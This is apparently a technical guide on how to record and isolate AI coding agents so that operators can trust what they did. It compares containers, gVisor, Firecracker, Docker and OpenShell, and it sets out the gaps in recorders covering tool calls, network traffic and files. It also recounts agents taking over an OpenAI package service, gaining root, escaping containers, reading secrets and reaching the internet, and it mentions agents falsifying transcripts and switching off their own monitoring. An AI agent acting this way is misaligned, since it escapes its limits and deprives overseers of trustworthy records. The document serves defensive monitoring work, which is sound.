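### What agreement and disagreement show

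The second record should come from a source that the agent can't influence, but it doesn't have to be a log. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built HarnessAudit, a system for testing agents using evidence from channels they can't manipulate rather than their own reports. It records every tool call, use of a resource and message between agents, and takes a snapshot of the environment before and after each run. The researchers tested it with simulated services that they controlled, so their results don't show how well the approach would work on a virtual machine with a hostile root user. The idea still applies to virtual machines, though. If a transcript shows that a command created a file but the host's snapshot of the disk doesn't contain it, that is a reason to doubt the transcript, and it doesn't depend on any program in the guest.

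Suppose that a transcript, an in-guest log and a host-side network log all show a download at about the same time. The network log confirms that a connection took place, the in-guest log identifies the program that opened it, and the transcript links it to the agent's request. Together they support a much more specific conclusion than any one of them alone, but that conclusion relies mainly on the network log. An agent with guest root could have made the in-guest log match a false result in the transcript, so if there is reason to suspect a takeover, a match between those two adds little. Even if all three records agree about the download, they may be missing other things the agent did.

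Disagreement between the two logs is often more informative than agreement, but it takes work to interpret. If the host recorded a connection that is missing from the in-guest log, the logging rules may not have covered it, a buffer may have overflowed, or an agent may have removed the entry. An investigator can check the rules and see how busy the machine was at the time. If a rule should have matched and the machine was nearly idle, tampering becomes a much more serious possibility. Losses under load therefore matter even to someone interested only in attacks, because a missing entry is weak evidence of tampering on a machine that regularly drops entries.

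In the opposite case, the in-guest log lists a connection that the host never recorded. The connection may have failed before it left the guest, or the entry may be false. The guest may also have a route out that the host's recorder doesn't cover, which would be a serious fault in the recorder. An investigator should check for such a route first, because every other conclusion from the host-side log depends on there being none.

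A builder has to prepare for these comparisons. The transcripts that METR received gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. The investigators had to estimate those times, and they checked their method against exact times that OpenAI recovered for 20 tool calls. With thousands of connections a minute, an estimate may be too imprecise to match a command to the traffic it caused. The harness should number each tool call and record when it sent the command and when it received the result. The host should stamp in-guest entries with its own clock as they arrive, because anyone with root in the guest can also change the guest's clock.

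When the logs disagree about an event that crossed the VM boundary, the host-side log deserves more trust, as long as the host is sound. When the event stayed inside the guest, the host may have no record to compare with the in-guest log. Comparing the logs can still help, because an unexplained mismatch elsewhere in the run is a reason to doubt everything the guest recorded from then on. Entries copied out of the guest well before the first such mismatch are safer to rely on, though not certain, since an agent may have had root for some time before doing anything detectable from the host.

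## Choosing the isolation boundary

A host-side log is more trustworthy than an in-guest log only while the agent stays in the guest. The isolation boundary keeps it there by stopping code in the guest from reading or changing anything outside it. Builders mostly choose between a container, a kernel that runs as an ordinary program, a small virtual machine and a separate physical machine. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* places the first three on a spectrum by how much work they move out of the host's kernel and into an isolated guest. Moving work into the guest generally strengthens the boundary but hides some of that work from a recorder on the host.

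### Containers that share the host's kernel

The host's kernel carries out a container's system calls and limits which files, processes and network connections the container can see. A filter called seccomp-bpf can refuse some of those calls. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes this filter as the most important part of a container's isolation.

A strict system call filter breaks programs. A trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, but a typical installation of Ubuntu, a common version of Linux, needed 224 in 2015, plus 52 kinds of ioctl (a request that controls a device). A coding agent installs and runs software that nobody chose in advance, so its operator can't block many of these calls. Blocking the rarely used ones is still worthwhile, since research cited by Agache and colleagues found only 3% of kernel bugs in frequently used code.

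Containers add little overhead because they have no second kernel to start or keep in memory. They also make system calls most visible to the host. But the same kernel both handles and logs the agent's calls, so an agent that exploits a serious flaw in it can break the boundary and gain control of the recorder in one step.

### gVisor's kernel in user space

gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a second kernel between the agent and the host. A program called the Sentry intercepts the agent's system calls and carries them out itself. It runs in user space, which means that it has the limited rights of an ordinary program. Helper processes called Gofers handle files. According to the gVisor project (2019), both can make only limited, filtered calls to the host.

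An agent that becomes root in a gVisor container controls the programs and files there, but not the Sentry. To reach the host's kernel, it would have to take over the Sentry and then find a flaw in one of the calls that the filter still allows.

The filter adds overhead because the host's kernel checks every call that gVisor makes. *Optimizing seccomp usage in gVisor* (Perot, 2024) describes months of work to reduce this overhead. Guests should start quickly, since gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* advertises start-up times similar to those of an ordinary process.

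Settings can weaken this boundary. gVisor has its own network software, but an operator can make it use the host's instead, which is sometimes faster. In this mode the Sentry may make 15 additional system calls, and the gVisor project (2020) warns that the change weakens its security model. gVisor also passes GPU requests to the host's drivers, so an agent that needs a GPU can reach more of the host's kernel code.

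Operators can attach probes to gVisor that report events in the sandbox as they happen. Root access alone in the container is not enough to switch these probes off, but an agent that takes over the Sentry may be able to falsify their reports. A recorder in a separate process on the host would remain safe until the agent also got past the host's filter.

### Small virtual machines

Designers of virtual machines assume from the start that the guest's kernel may be hostile. The guest can reach the processor's virtualisation features and the virtual devices that the host provides, such as a disk and a network card. The software behind these devices can be very large. QEMU, a widely used example, has more than 1.4 million lines of code, supports over 40 devices and can require up to 270 different system calls.

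Amazon Web Services built Firecracker as a much smaller replacement. It has about 50,000 lines and provides only network and disk devices, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller. Before the guest starts, a wrapper limits the Firecracker process to 24 system calls and 30 kinds of ioctl. The 24 calls are not directly comparable with the 224 that Ubuntu needs, because a program in a container can make its calls immediately, while an agent in a Firecracker guest would first have to take over the Firecracker process.

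Firecracker's 50,000 lines are only part of the trusted computing base. Firecracker also relies on KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines, which adds another 120,000 lines. It uses the rest of the host's kernel to schedule work, manage memory and reach the disk, which Agache and colleagues acknowledge enlarges the trusted computing base. The total is far larger than the research hypervisors of around 30,000 lines that Garfinkel and Rosenblum cited.

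In Agache and colleagues' tests, each Firecracker guest used about 3 MB of memory beyond its own allocation, compared with about 131 MB for QEMU. Firecracker guests start in under 125 milliseconds with a minimal kernel, and Ubuntu's standard kernel adds 900 milliseconds. Either delay is small for an agent that spends seconds waiting for its model.

Disk speed may matter more to a coding agent. The version Agache and colleagues tested reached about 13,000 small reads per second on hardware capable of more than 340,000. Network speed was about 15 gigabits per second, roughly a third of the host's speed. These results are from 2020, and the researchers expected to remove the disk limit.

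Firecracker gives the guest a virtual disk instead of access to a host folder, because file-system code is large and complex and would expose more of the host's kernel. This is a good security decision, but it means the recorder gets disk blocks instead of the named files it would get from a shared folder.

Agents and other programs can escape from virtual machines. In 2020, for example, VMware issued a security advisory for flaws in its virtual graphics, USB and network devices that could lead to an escape. Giving a virtual machine fewer devices reduces the number of places where such flaws can occur, but does not rule them out.

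Processor flaws can also let a guest read memory that belongs to the host or to another guest. Agache and colleagues recommend several precautions, including turning off the feature that lets two threads share a processor core. Reading memory could reveal a key that the recorder uses to sign log entries, which is a good reason to keep that key on another machine, though it doesn't by itself let an agent change a log.

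### A separate physical machine

An operator can also run the agent on its own physical computer and the recorder on another, so that the two share no kernel, hypervisor or memory. The agent can still reach the network, and perhaps the equipment that the operator uses to start and reinstall the agent's machine, so the operator has to secure both.

Giving the agent its own computer removes most of what a recorder can see from outside, leaving network traffic but not the disk. A recorder on that computer is no better protected than one inside a guest. The agent's changes may also affect the next run unless the operator reinstalls everything.

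It is also expensive, since a server that could run thousands of Firecracker guests serves a single agent. For a dangerous evaluation, it is better to dedicate one computer to a single small virtual machine and its recorder. The disk and network can still be monitored from the host, and an agent that escapes reaches a machine that holds little else of value.

| Boundary | What the agent can reach | Start-up and overhead | View from outside |
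|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel, except for blocked calls; Ubuntu typically needs 224 calls | Like an ordinary process | System calls, files and network traffic |
| gVisor | The Sentry, which makes filtered calls to the host; 15 more calls with the host's network software | Starts like a process, according to the project; extra work on system calls | Sandbox events through probes, files and network traffic |
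| Firecracker | KVM and a few virtual devices; 24 calls after taking over the Firecracker process | Under 125 milliseconds and about 3 MB per guest; slower disk and network | Disk blocks and network traffic |
| Separate machine | The network and any management equipment | Full speed, but a whole machine for each agent | Network traffic |

For most coding agents, a small virtual machine is the best default. It isolates the agent without having to block system calls that the agent's tools may need, uses little memory, and starts quickly. gVisor is a reasonable alternative where virtual machines are unavailable or the operator wants a more detailed view from outside. An ordinary container is adequate against mistakes, but it is a weak boundary for an agent that may try to break out.

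### When one boundary contains another

Many installations run containers inside virtual machines. Lambda, Amazon's service for running short programs, originally gave each program a container and each customer a virtual machine, so two customers were better separated than two programs belonging to the same customer.

Only the boundaries between a recorder and the agent protect the recorder. If the recorder is outside the agent's container but inside the same virtual machine, the container is its only protection. An agent that gains root in the virtual machine can change the recorder, and the hypervisor does not prevent this.

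This mistake is easy to make because people often call the machine that runs a container its "host", even when that machine is virtual. Someone who rents a virtual machine from a cloud provider usually can't install a recorder underneath it. They can instead send the agent's network traffic through a second virtual machine that records it. If the provider allows it, they can also run the agent in a small virtual machine inside the rented one and keep the recorder outside the inner machine.

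Amazon later moved Lambda to Firecracker, with one program in each virtual machine and the logging and monitoring software outside on the physical machine. A small control program inside the guest still exchanges messages with a manager outside, and Agache and colleagues point out that this exchange is important for security. An agent's harness has a similar connection to the guest. It reads replies that a hostile guest may have written, so a flaw in how it processes them could let the agent escape the virtual machine.

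### How isolation failed in July 2026

OpenAI ran its hacking evaluation in containers with no direct internet access, but the agents could fetch software from a shared package service. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had used this service to exchange messages since May, and on 26 June they gained administrative control of it. A monitoring alert the next day led responders to the evaluation, but they advised that stopping it was unnecessary.

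The service became unavailable on 4 July under the load from the agents. OpenAI then discovered the takeover, rebuilt the service and restricted what agents could request from it. The evaluations resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another flaw in the service and reached the public internet through it.

On 9 July, an agent obtained root in the virtual machine that contained its sandbox, and later that night a second agent independently did the same. The second agent tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. It then got out through the package service.

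With root access to the virtual machine, the agent could have tampered with any recorder inside it, whether in the agent's container or beside it. A recorder at the network controls would have been safe and could have logged the blocked attempt. But its log might not have shown that what followed was important, because traffic to the package service was normal. To trace the route to the internet, an investigator would also have needed a record of the service's own outgoing connections.

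Other agents had reached the internet the day before, so a stronger sandbox would not have been enough to prevent the incident. A service outside the boundary could make connections for the agents, so they didn't need to defeat the hypervisor.

On 13 July, agents ran their own code in the package service and again obtained administrative control. On 19 July, they broke out of one of the service's containers and gained root on the worker node, the machine in the cluster that ran the container. This machine hosted the package service, not the agents' own sandbox. That day, agents also gained administrative control of the cluster.

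| Event | Recorder positions within the agents' reach | Positions still protected from that step |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July: root in the virtual machine around a sandbox | In the container, or beside it in the same virtual machine | On the physical host, or at the network controls outside the virtual machine |
| 13 July: control of the package service | In the service, including its own log | On a network path outside the service |
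| 19 July: root on the service's worker node and control of the cluster | On that node, and potentially on any machine or storage that the cluster's administrators control | On a separate system whose credentials are not available from the cluster |

These are positions that the agents could have attacked. OpenAI does not report that they altered a recorder on the host.

The last row depends on where the operator keeps credentials. Agents read 956 secrets from a cloud storage service for passwords and keys more than an hour before they gained root on the worker node. These secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool. OpenAI mentions no use of these credentials, but a recorder is poorly protected if the agent can obtain credentials that let it impersonate or reconfigure the recorder.

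Unusual calls to identity systems, which control who may use which service, triggered the alert that led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July. The alert came nearly four hours before the agents gained root on the node. This is good evidence for recording administrative activity as well as the guest, since an agent may have to request access from other systems before it can take over a host. However, responders did not begin stopping the evaluation until more than an hour and a half after the agents took over the node.

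The response could also have destroyed evidence. OpenAI reinstalled the compromised nodes, which would normally erase any log stored only there. It preserved the package service's storage before taking the service offline on 5 July. Operators should likewise preserve a compromised host's storage before reinstalling it.

### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI required all work in this research environment to run in small virtual machines. It initially blocked all outbound network access and later removed the package service from the environment. Its longer-term plan requires virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted code from models and adds two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster. The plan also adds more sensors on the hosts to detect unusual behaviour, such as a program gaining rights it should not have.

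The virtual machines should make it harder for an agent to get from its sandbox to the host machine, but the network layers more directly address how agents reached the internet. Having two layers helps only if no single failure can disable both. If the same administrator password controls the network rules for both the sandbox and the cluster, anyone who steals it can disable both layers. OpenAI also plans to prevent workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries, which would protect a recorder on the network path as well.

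Sensors on hosts can detect activity that never reaches the network, but an agent that takes over a host also controls that host's sensors. In its new design, OpenAI assumes that an agent may compromise a workload, a service or a whole machine.

### Shared services and the recorder's settings

gVisor's *Security Model* warns that an attacker need not break out of a container if a vulnerable service is within reach, and the July incident supports this warning. The document describes a sandbox as "not a substitute for a secure architecture". For each service or credential the guest can reach, a builder should therefore ask whether an agent that controlled it could get to the recorder, the recorder's storage or the network path the recorder monitors.

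The answer can change even if nobody changes the sandbox. A developer might give a package service permission to contact another system, or store the log server's password where a build program can read it. OpenAI warns that several apparently unrelated changes can combine over days or weeks to open a gap. The operator should ask the question again whenever one of the connected systems changes.

An agent with legitimate access to the recorder's settings can weaken or disable recording without breaching the isolation boundary. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents doing ordinary coding work had weakened their own monitoring, and that others had launched workloads with monitoring turned off. The agent must therefore be unable to edit the recorder's settings, directly or through a service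 that acts for it.

The recorder's settings should be stored outside any code repository that a coding agent can change. These settings include the rules for what to record, the address that receives the entries, the list of people who receive alerts, and the tests that check whether recording works. A separate account should own them, and a person should approve any changes. The system that creates guests should connect each new one to the recorder automatically and refuse to start it if the connection fails. Otherwise, an agent could start an unrecorded guest and continue its work there.

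## Recording what crosses the boundary: tool calls, network traffic and files

Even a recorder whose settings the agent cannot change can log only what reaches it. Outside the guest, it receives mainly tool calls, network traffic and files. Suppose a company asks an agent to chart its sales. The agent installs a charting package and runs a Python script. The script reads customers.csv, a 2 MB file in the project folder, and uploads it to an outside server. The agent may have written the upload into the script, or a malicious package may have added it. An investigator would want to know which file left the guest, where it went and what sent it.

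### Tool calls

A harness outside the guest can log each tool call. When the model requests a tool, the harness records the tool's name, the arguments and the time before passing the command into the guest. If it recorded them afterwards, a command that crashed the harness might leave no trace. The harness also logs the reply, which contains the printed output and an exit code indicating success or failure. The reply still comes from inside the guest, so it can be false, as OpenAI's falsified transcripts showed.

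For the sales chart, the log would contain the installation command, the command that started the script, and whatever each printed. It would not show the upload unless the script printed something about it. If the agent wrote the script through an earlier tool call, the transcript contains the script's text, and a reader can look for the upload there. If the package's code does the uploading, the transcript may contain only the package's name. The log would also omit any programs the script starts, because the harness sends one command and receives one reply, however many processes run.

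Background jobs also make timing misleading. A command can start a program that keeps running after the command returns. If that program uploads the file ten minutes later, during an unrelated tool call, an investigator who matches the records by time would attribute the upload to the wrong command. Traffic that leaves while no tool call is running is easier to interpret, because it must come from the guest's own system software or from something that an earlier command left behind. It therefore helps to record beforehand what an idle guest normally sends.

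A tool with a narrow purpose leaves a clearer log entry than a shell, provided the harness also logs which files or records the tool accessed. Most of the violations Liu and colleagues found in their tests involved accessing resources or passing information between agents. A list of tool names would not show that an agent had used a permitted tool on someone else's records.

Some products run the harness inside the guest, including Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in small virtual machines on a developer's computer. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, the agent can use administrator rights in its virtual machine, so it could alter any transcript stored there. Docker's *Architecture* describes a gateway on the host's side of the boundary, and the host can still record tool calls that go through it. The gateway connects agents to tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP),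 a common standard for this purpose. Commands that the agent runs in its own shell do not pass through the gateway.

Some MCP tools run as programs on the host. Such a tool can read a host file or open a connection without any data passing through the guest's network card or disk. Only the gateway and the tool's own log would then record the action.

A harness in the guest also has to contact its model over the network. A proxy outside the guest that decrypts this traffic can record the prompts and replies, including the tool calls the model proposed and the results the harness reported. This record does not prove that the harness ran the commands as proposed.

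### Network traffic

A virtual network card is software that behaves like a physical one. Abdollahi and colleagues describe how this works in virtio, a widely used standard for virtual devices. A driver in the guest places the data in memory that it shares with the host, adds the location to a queue and signals the host. Software on the host then collects the data and processes the request. If the guest has no other route out, every packet goes through this software, even if the agent has root access in the guest. This includes packets from background jobs that don't appear in any tool call.

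The host can log the packets directly or force connections through a proxy. A program configured to use a forward proxy connects to it and names the site it wants. The host can redirect other programs' connections to a transparent proxy, which they don't need to be configured to use. Docker uses both kinds of proxy for TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic. It blocks ICMP, the protocol used by the "ping" command, and by default it also blocks outbound UDP, a simpler protocol that some web connections use. Docker applies its network policy to name lookups too. A builder should log these lookups, since each one can carry text out of the guest.

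OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for confining agents, removes the network card when it runs an agent in a virtual machine. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture*, a component inside the guest intercepts each program's attempt to connect, identifies the program and passes the request through a private channel to a supervisor on the host. The supervisor checks the request against the policy, looks up the address and opens the connection itself. A process that evades the component in the guest has no other route to the network.

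The simplest network record contains only metadata, such as addresses, times and the amount of data sent in each direction. In the example, it would list a connection to the upload server with about 2 MB going out, which is unusual for a program that is only fetching something. TLS, the encryption behind secure web connections, hides the web path, the file's name and contents, and the server's reply. The server's name usually remains visible because the program sends it at the start of the connection, although a newer TLS option hides it too. Even when the name is visible, the guest supplies it, and it need not match the machine at the address.

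Storing the encrypted packets in full adds little. Modern TLS uses temporary keys for each connection, so nobody can decrypt the packets later unless someone also kept those keys.

To read the contents, the proxy has to stand in for the server. The operator first configures the guest's programs to trust a certificate authority, whose signature confirms a server's identity. When a program connects to a site, the proxy presents a certificate for that site signed by this authority. The program accepts it and sets up an encrypted connection with the proxy, which reads the request and makes a second encrypted connection to the real server.

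In June 2026, NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* described a version of this method that creates a new certificate authority for each sandbox, so a stolen signing key would endanger only one sandbox. Some connections fail under this method because the program accepts only a particular certificate or the server requires one from the client. OpenShell's operator can exempt such a destination, but the proxy then relays the encrypted data without reading it.

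A recorder that can decrypt a connection doesn't necessarily log its contents. The June version of OpenShell decrypted most TLS connections by default but logged individual web requests only for destinations where the operator had turned on inspection. Docker records a request's method and path if the policy requires approval of each web request, but it leaves out the query string, the part of an address after the question mark. The query string often contains search terms, and a program can also use it to send data out. Even a full record of the decrypted traffic would not reveal the contents of a file that the agent had encrypted before sending it.

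A proxy can also hold the real credentials and swap them in for the agent's fake ones, as in Airlock. Docker's proxy on the host does the same, and Docker explains that the proxy must decrypt an encrypted request to change part of it.

Besides protecting the key, this arrangement can let the company check whether the proxy's log is complete, and the agent cannot influence that check from inside the guest. If the company gives each guest its own key for an online service and keeps that key only in the proxy, the service's log of the key's use should match the proxy's log. If a request appears only in the service's log, the proxy has lost an entry or someone has used the key elsewhere.

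The check covers only requests that use the protected key. The script could upload customers.csv to a server that requires no key, or use another key it found in the project folder. Docker also lets guest programs use the developer's SSH keys, which give access to remote machines and code repositories. The private keys stay on the host, but any process in the guest can authenticate with them. The SSH connection has its own encryption, so a web proxy can't read it.

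| Method | What the host can log | What encryption still hides |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | Addresses, times, amounts of data and usually the server's name | Paths, contents and replies |
| Decryption with an installed certificate | Paths, contents and replies as well | Data that the agent encrypted before sending, and everything on exempt connections |
| Proxy that holds the credentials | The same on connections it decrypts, and which protected credential each request used | The same as with an installed certificate |

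For the company's coding agent, decryption is worth the trouble on approved sites where anyone can open an account. In metadata alone, an upload to a stranger's account on a code-hosting site looks much like an upload to the company's account. Decryption reveals the URL path, which often distinguishes the two. For a destination that the company fully controls, metadata may be enough because the server's log contains the rest.

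### Files

The host can give the guest a virtual disk or share a folder with it, and a recorder gets very different information from each.

A virtual disk is often one large file on the host that the guest treats as a physical disk. The guest's file system divides it into numbered blocks and keeps tables that connect them to file names. When a program saves a file, the host receives requests to write certain blocks, but the requests don't include the name of the file or the program. A recorder can work out the file's name by reading the same tables if it can parse their format and the guest hasn't encrypted the disk, but it then depends on tables that the guest wrote.

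Disk writes also reach the host later than programs in the guest make them. When a program writes to a file, the guest's kernel normally copies the data into memory and reports success immediately. It sends the blocks to the disk afterwards, often after several seconds and sometimes after half a minute. It may combine neighbouring blocks and send them in a different order from the one programs wrote them in. Several edits to one file can therefore reach the host as a single write, and a temporary file that a program soon deletes may never reach the host.

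A block's arrival on the host shows that the data existed by then, but not when a program wrote it. An investigator should therefore be careful about using disk records to order two events that happened close together. A program can make the kernel write its data to disk immediately, as databases often do, but an investigator can't assume that it did.

Disk records are even less informative about reading. The kernel keeps recently used data in memory, so the script could read customers.csv without causing a disk request. The kernel also fetches blocks before any program requests them, so a disk request doesn't prove that a program used everything the disk returned.

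A snapshot preserves the disk at one moment. By comparing snapshots from before and after a run, an investigator can recover the installed package, the script and any changed files. The comparison doesn't show the steps that produced those changes, and it misses files that a program created and deleted between the snapshots. A snapshot taken while the guest is running also lacks data that the guest hasn't yet written to the disk, as the disk would after a power cut. The host can send the guest a request to write this data first, but a hostile guest may ignore it.

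A shared folder gives the host a much more readable view of file activity. The guest sends requests to open, read, write or rename named files, and a program on the host carries them out and can log them. Any process number attached to a request comes from the guest's kernel, so the host has not observed it independently. Docker caches file reads in memory by default to reduce the number of requests through the shared folder, so a recorder there may count fewer reads than the agent made.

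A file's name may also be misleading, because a hard link gives the same data a second name. Docker warns that if a file in the shared folder is a hard link to one outside it, the agent can read and change the outside file, while the access policy checks only the name inside the folder. A log of names would then show what looks like a harmless project file. If the recorder also logs the host's internal number for the file, an investigator can tell that both names refer to the same data.

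How much the host can record depends on how Docker provides the project folder. With a direct mount, the agent works on the developer's own files, and its requests for them reach the host. In clone mode, the agent can read the developer's repository but edits a private copy inside the virtual machine. This protects the repository well, since edits reach it only when the developer fetches them. However, if the script reads customers.csv from the private copy, no request for the file passes through the shared folder. The agent can also still read any secrets in the developer's folder, even in files that aren't part of the repository.

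With a direct mount, a recorder should flag changes to files that run automatically. The agent can add a script that runs on the developer's computer at the next commit, possibly days later. Docker warns that the usual command for listing changes does not show these scripts. A log of file writes would still include them and would link a script that runs later to the agent's run.

### What Docker and OpenShell record

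Docker's audit records come from a daemon on the host, which Docker's *Audit logging* distinguishes from the command-line tool that developers use. The records identify the signed-in user, the sandbox, the target, the policy's decision and the rule that applied. According to Docker, they "never contain prompt content, agent output, or parameter values". A tool call's record may include parameter names, so a reader might learn that a message had a recipient but not who it was.

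These limits protect privacy and are sensible for a log that covers many employees, but they make the log unsuitable as the only evidence of what an agent did. The fields that Docker lists for connections and web requests don't include the amount of data sent, so a 2 MB upload can look the same as a request of a few bytes.

The records describe decisions, so an "allow" entry shows that the policy permitted a connection but not that an upload succeeded. Docker's format has a category for the outcomes of actions, but Docker's *Local audit logs* lists only policy decisions and the start and end of each daemon run as records that the daemon writes.

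When a network request needs approval, Docker blocks it and asks the user. If the user agrees, Docker logs the approval in a second record but does not resend the blocked request. Docker's sample record of an approved web request therefore doesn't prove that anyone sent it again. To establish that, an investigator needs a later "allow" entry, and preferably the receiving server's log.

Another of Docker's samples has the opposite problem. Docker introduces it as a request that a rule blocked, and the record shows the decision as a denial. But it also lists the enforcement mode as "audit", in which Docker notes the decision without enforcing the policy. The rule came from a local policy rather than the organisation's, which may explain the apparent contradiction. Still, a reader with only this record could not be sure whether the connection took place.

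Docker creates these records only for sandboxes on developers' machines, and only for signed-in users who have a particular licence and an organisation policy in force. A record may therefore be missing because the user had no licence. A process in the sandbox can also write to the host's clipboard or request an SSH signature, but Docker's list of action types has no specific entry for either.

OpenShell records more about the source of a connection. In a sample entry from NVIDIA's *Sandbox Logging*, the program /usr/bin/curl (process ID 58) connects to api.github.com under a rule that allows it. Another entry, 72 milliseconds later, gives the method and address of the web request.

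The destination and the program's name appear in the same line but come from different places. The supervisor gets the destination from the connection it opens itself, and the program's name from the component beside the agent, which reads it from the kernel's list of running processes. NVIDIA describes the result as the real program and "not a path the agent claims". That description is fair if the agent has ordinary rights, but not if it controls the guest's kernel. Abdollahi and colleagues, who adapted OpenShell for Airlock, treat the component as untrusted.

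The same kind of entry was weaker evidence earlier in 2026. In May, NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* still described the supervisor as inside every sandbox, and an April version of NVIDIA's *OCSF JSON Export* showed the detailed log file there too. The current design moves both outside. A company with older logs should check which version produced them before relying on the destination they record.

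OpenShell can also forward traces that the agent's own software produces, such as records of model calls and tool use. According to NVIDIA's *Observability Overview*, the supervisor adds the sandbox's identity and labels the trace as coming from the agent. The label helps keep readers from mistaking the agent's own account for an outside observation.

| Field or record | Product | Where it comes from |
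|---|---|---|
| Time | Both | Outside, from the software that writes the entry |
| Destination and port | Both | Outside; the guest requests them, and the proxy or supervisor acts on them |
| Web method and path | Both, where inspection applies | Outside, from the request after decryption |
| Decision and rule | Both | Outside, from the policy check |
| User, organisation and machine | Docker | Outside; the user is whoever signed in, not necessarily whoever instructed the agent |
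| User's approval | Docker | Outside, from the user's answer |
| Name of the agent | Docker, when it knows it | Unclear, so best treated as a label |
| Tool called through the gateway | Docker | Outside, without parameter values |
| Program and process number | OpenShell | Inside, from the component beside the agent |
| Limits on file access | OpenShell | Inside, and missing from the supervisor's log file |
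| Agent traces | OpenShell | Inside, apart from the identity and label that the supervisor adds |

Some of OpenShell's log entries record traffic that it did not inspect. For example, one of its inspection features lets binary messages through unread when they are sent over WebSocket, a web protocol for long-running exchanges. It logs that each message passed unread and how large it was. Other recorders should do the same, so that an investigator can tell whether traffic went uninspected or there was none.

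Other gaps leave no such entry. OpenShell freezes the agent if the supervisor's connection to the sandbox drops, but its log writers do not delay the agent's traffic and can lose entries when they fall behind. NVIDIA calls collection of the detailed records "best-effort, not a guarantee of complete audit history". The lack of an entry for an action in an OpenShell log is therefore weak evidence that the action did not happen.

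### Reconstructing the upload

Suppose that the company runs the harness outside the guest and shares the project folder with it, while the package goes onto the guest's virtual disk. The host logs requests for files in the shared folder, and the proxy decrypts web traffic and records the size of each upload. The policy allows the destination. (Both products can deny unlisted destinations, in which case the records would describe only an attempt.)

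| Step | Harness | Network | Files | Only in combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent installs the package | The command and its printed output | Connections to the package index and, with decryption, the files it delivered | Changed blocks, often seconds later; a snapshot gives the installed files | Whether the installed files match the delivered ones |
| The script reads customers.csv | The command that started the script | Nothing | The file's name and the time, unless a cache answers the request | Which command was running when the guest read the file |
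| The script uploads the file | Nothing, unless the script prints it | Destination, time and about 2 MB sent; with decryption, the contents | Nothing | Whether the data sent matches the file |

The match between the file and the upload is the most important link. Similar sizes and times suggest a match, but a busy agent may read many files of about 2 MB. Matching digests are much stronger evidence. The proxy has to calculate its digest from the file alone, because web forms often wrap an upload in extra text that would change the result. The host needs a digest of customers.csv as it was when the script read it, calculated either at that moment or later from a snapshot. If the two digests match, the company can establish that this file left the guest, and it doesn't have to keep another copy of its customers' data to do so.

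If the script had compressed or encrypted the file before uploading it, neither the size nor the digest would match. With a full recording of the decrypted traffic, the investigator could decompress an ordinary archive. If the archive were encrypted, only the order of events would connect the file to the upload, and another process might have sent something else at that moment.

The company would learn less from the products' standard records. Docker's would list the package index and the upload server, perhaps with a method and path, but not how much data was transferred or which program made the connection. OpenShell's would also name the program, but Python's package installer is a Python program, so the installation and the upload could both appear under python3. Their process numbers would differ, but that helps only if another record connects each number to a command.

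Even the company's fuller records don't show whether the script, the package or a background job sent the file. An investigator can recover the script and the package from a snapshot and look for code that could have uploaded it. If only the package contains such code, it is the likely cause. If neither does, a background job is more likely, although a program could also have deleted or changed the code before the snapshot. To identify the process directly, the investigator needs a record of what ran inside the guest.

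## Observing activity that stays inside the guest

To find out which process uploaded customers.csv, the company needs a record of programs starting, opening files and making connections inside the guest. The host's kernel can log all of these events for a container. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so the host has to interpret the guest's memory or run the guest a second time.

### Tracing a container's system calls

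*A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) found that most recent recorders use eBPF, a Linux feature for running small programs inside the kernel. An administrator on the host submits a program, and the kernel checks that it will finish and won't misuse memory. The administrator then attaches the program to a hook, such as the start of a system call. Whenever a process reaches the hook, the program copies details such as the process number and the file name into a buffer, and a daemon collects them. A root user in a container doesn't normally have the right to remove these programs from the host.

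For the sales chart, such a recorder could log that a python3 process ran with the script's name as its argument, opened customers.csv, and connected to the upload server. If no other process both opened the file and connected to the server, a background job would be an unlikely source of the upload. These records would not distinguish the agent's script from the malicious package, because Python normally runs a package's code inside the process that loaded it.

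The choice of hook affects accuracy. At the start of a system call, a file name may still be in the process's memory. If the process changes the name after the recorder reads it but before the kernel copies it, the log will name the wrong file. Houssel and colleagues found that 282 of Linux's 407 system calls take at least one argument of this kind, and that 96 of those use it for a file name or file handle. They favour attaching to the kernel's security checks, which run after the kernel has copied the arguments. A recorder that runs after all the other checks logs only operations the kernel allowed, though a separate log of refused attempts is useful for noticing an attack.

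A program attached to the security checks can also run for only one container, which reduces overhead. In Houssel and colleagues' tests, such a program added 0.45% to the processor time of a workload that started processes, 0.69% to one that accepted network connections and 7.89% to one that created files. Each test recorded a single type of event, so recording more types will increase the overhead.

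Complete recorders did much worse. Houssel and colleagues tested five. Four of them build a graph of how processes and files affected one another, and these lost 90 to 100% of events in most of the tests. The fifth, eAudit, lost none while recording 81 system calls, with an overhead of 5.9% on the network test and 12% on the file test. It writes out raw events and leaves building the graph until later. The tests used bursts of about 50,000 operations, which is probably more than most agents produce, but it would still be better to store the raw events first and analyse them on another machine.

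### Linking system calls to the agent's requests

A system-call log doesn't show which of the model's replies led to a call. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a recorder that tries to connect the two. It attaches eBPF programs to the kernel and to the agent's encryption library, where the model's replies are readable. It then links a reply to later system calls by checking whether the process descends from the agent, whether the call came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the reply, and whether the call's arguments match text in the reply. A second language model searches the combined trace for suspicious behaviour.

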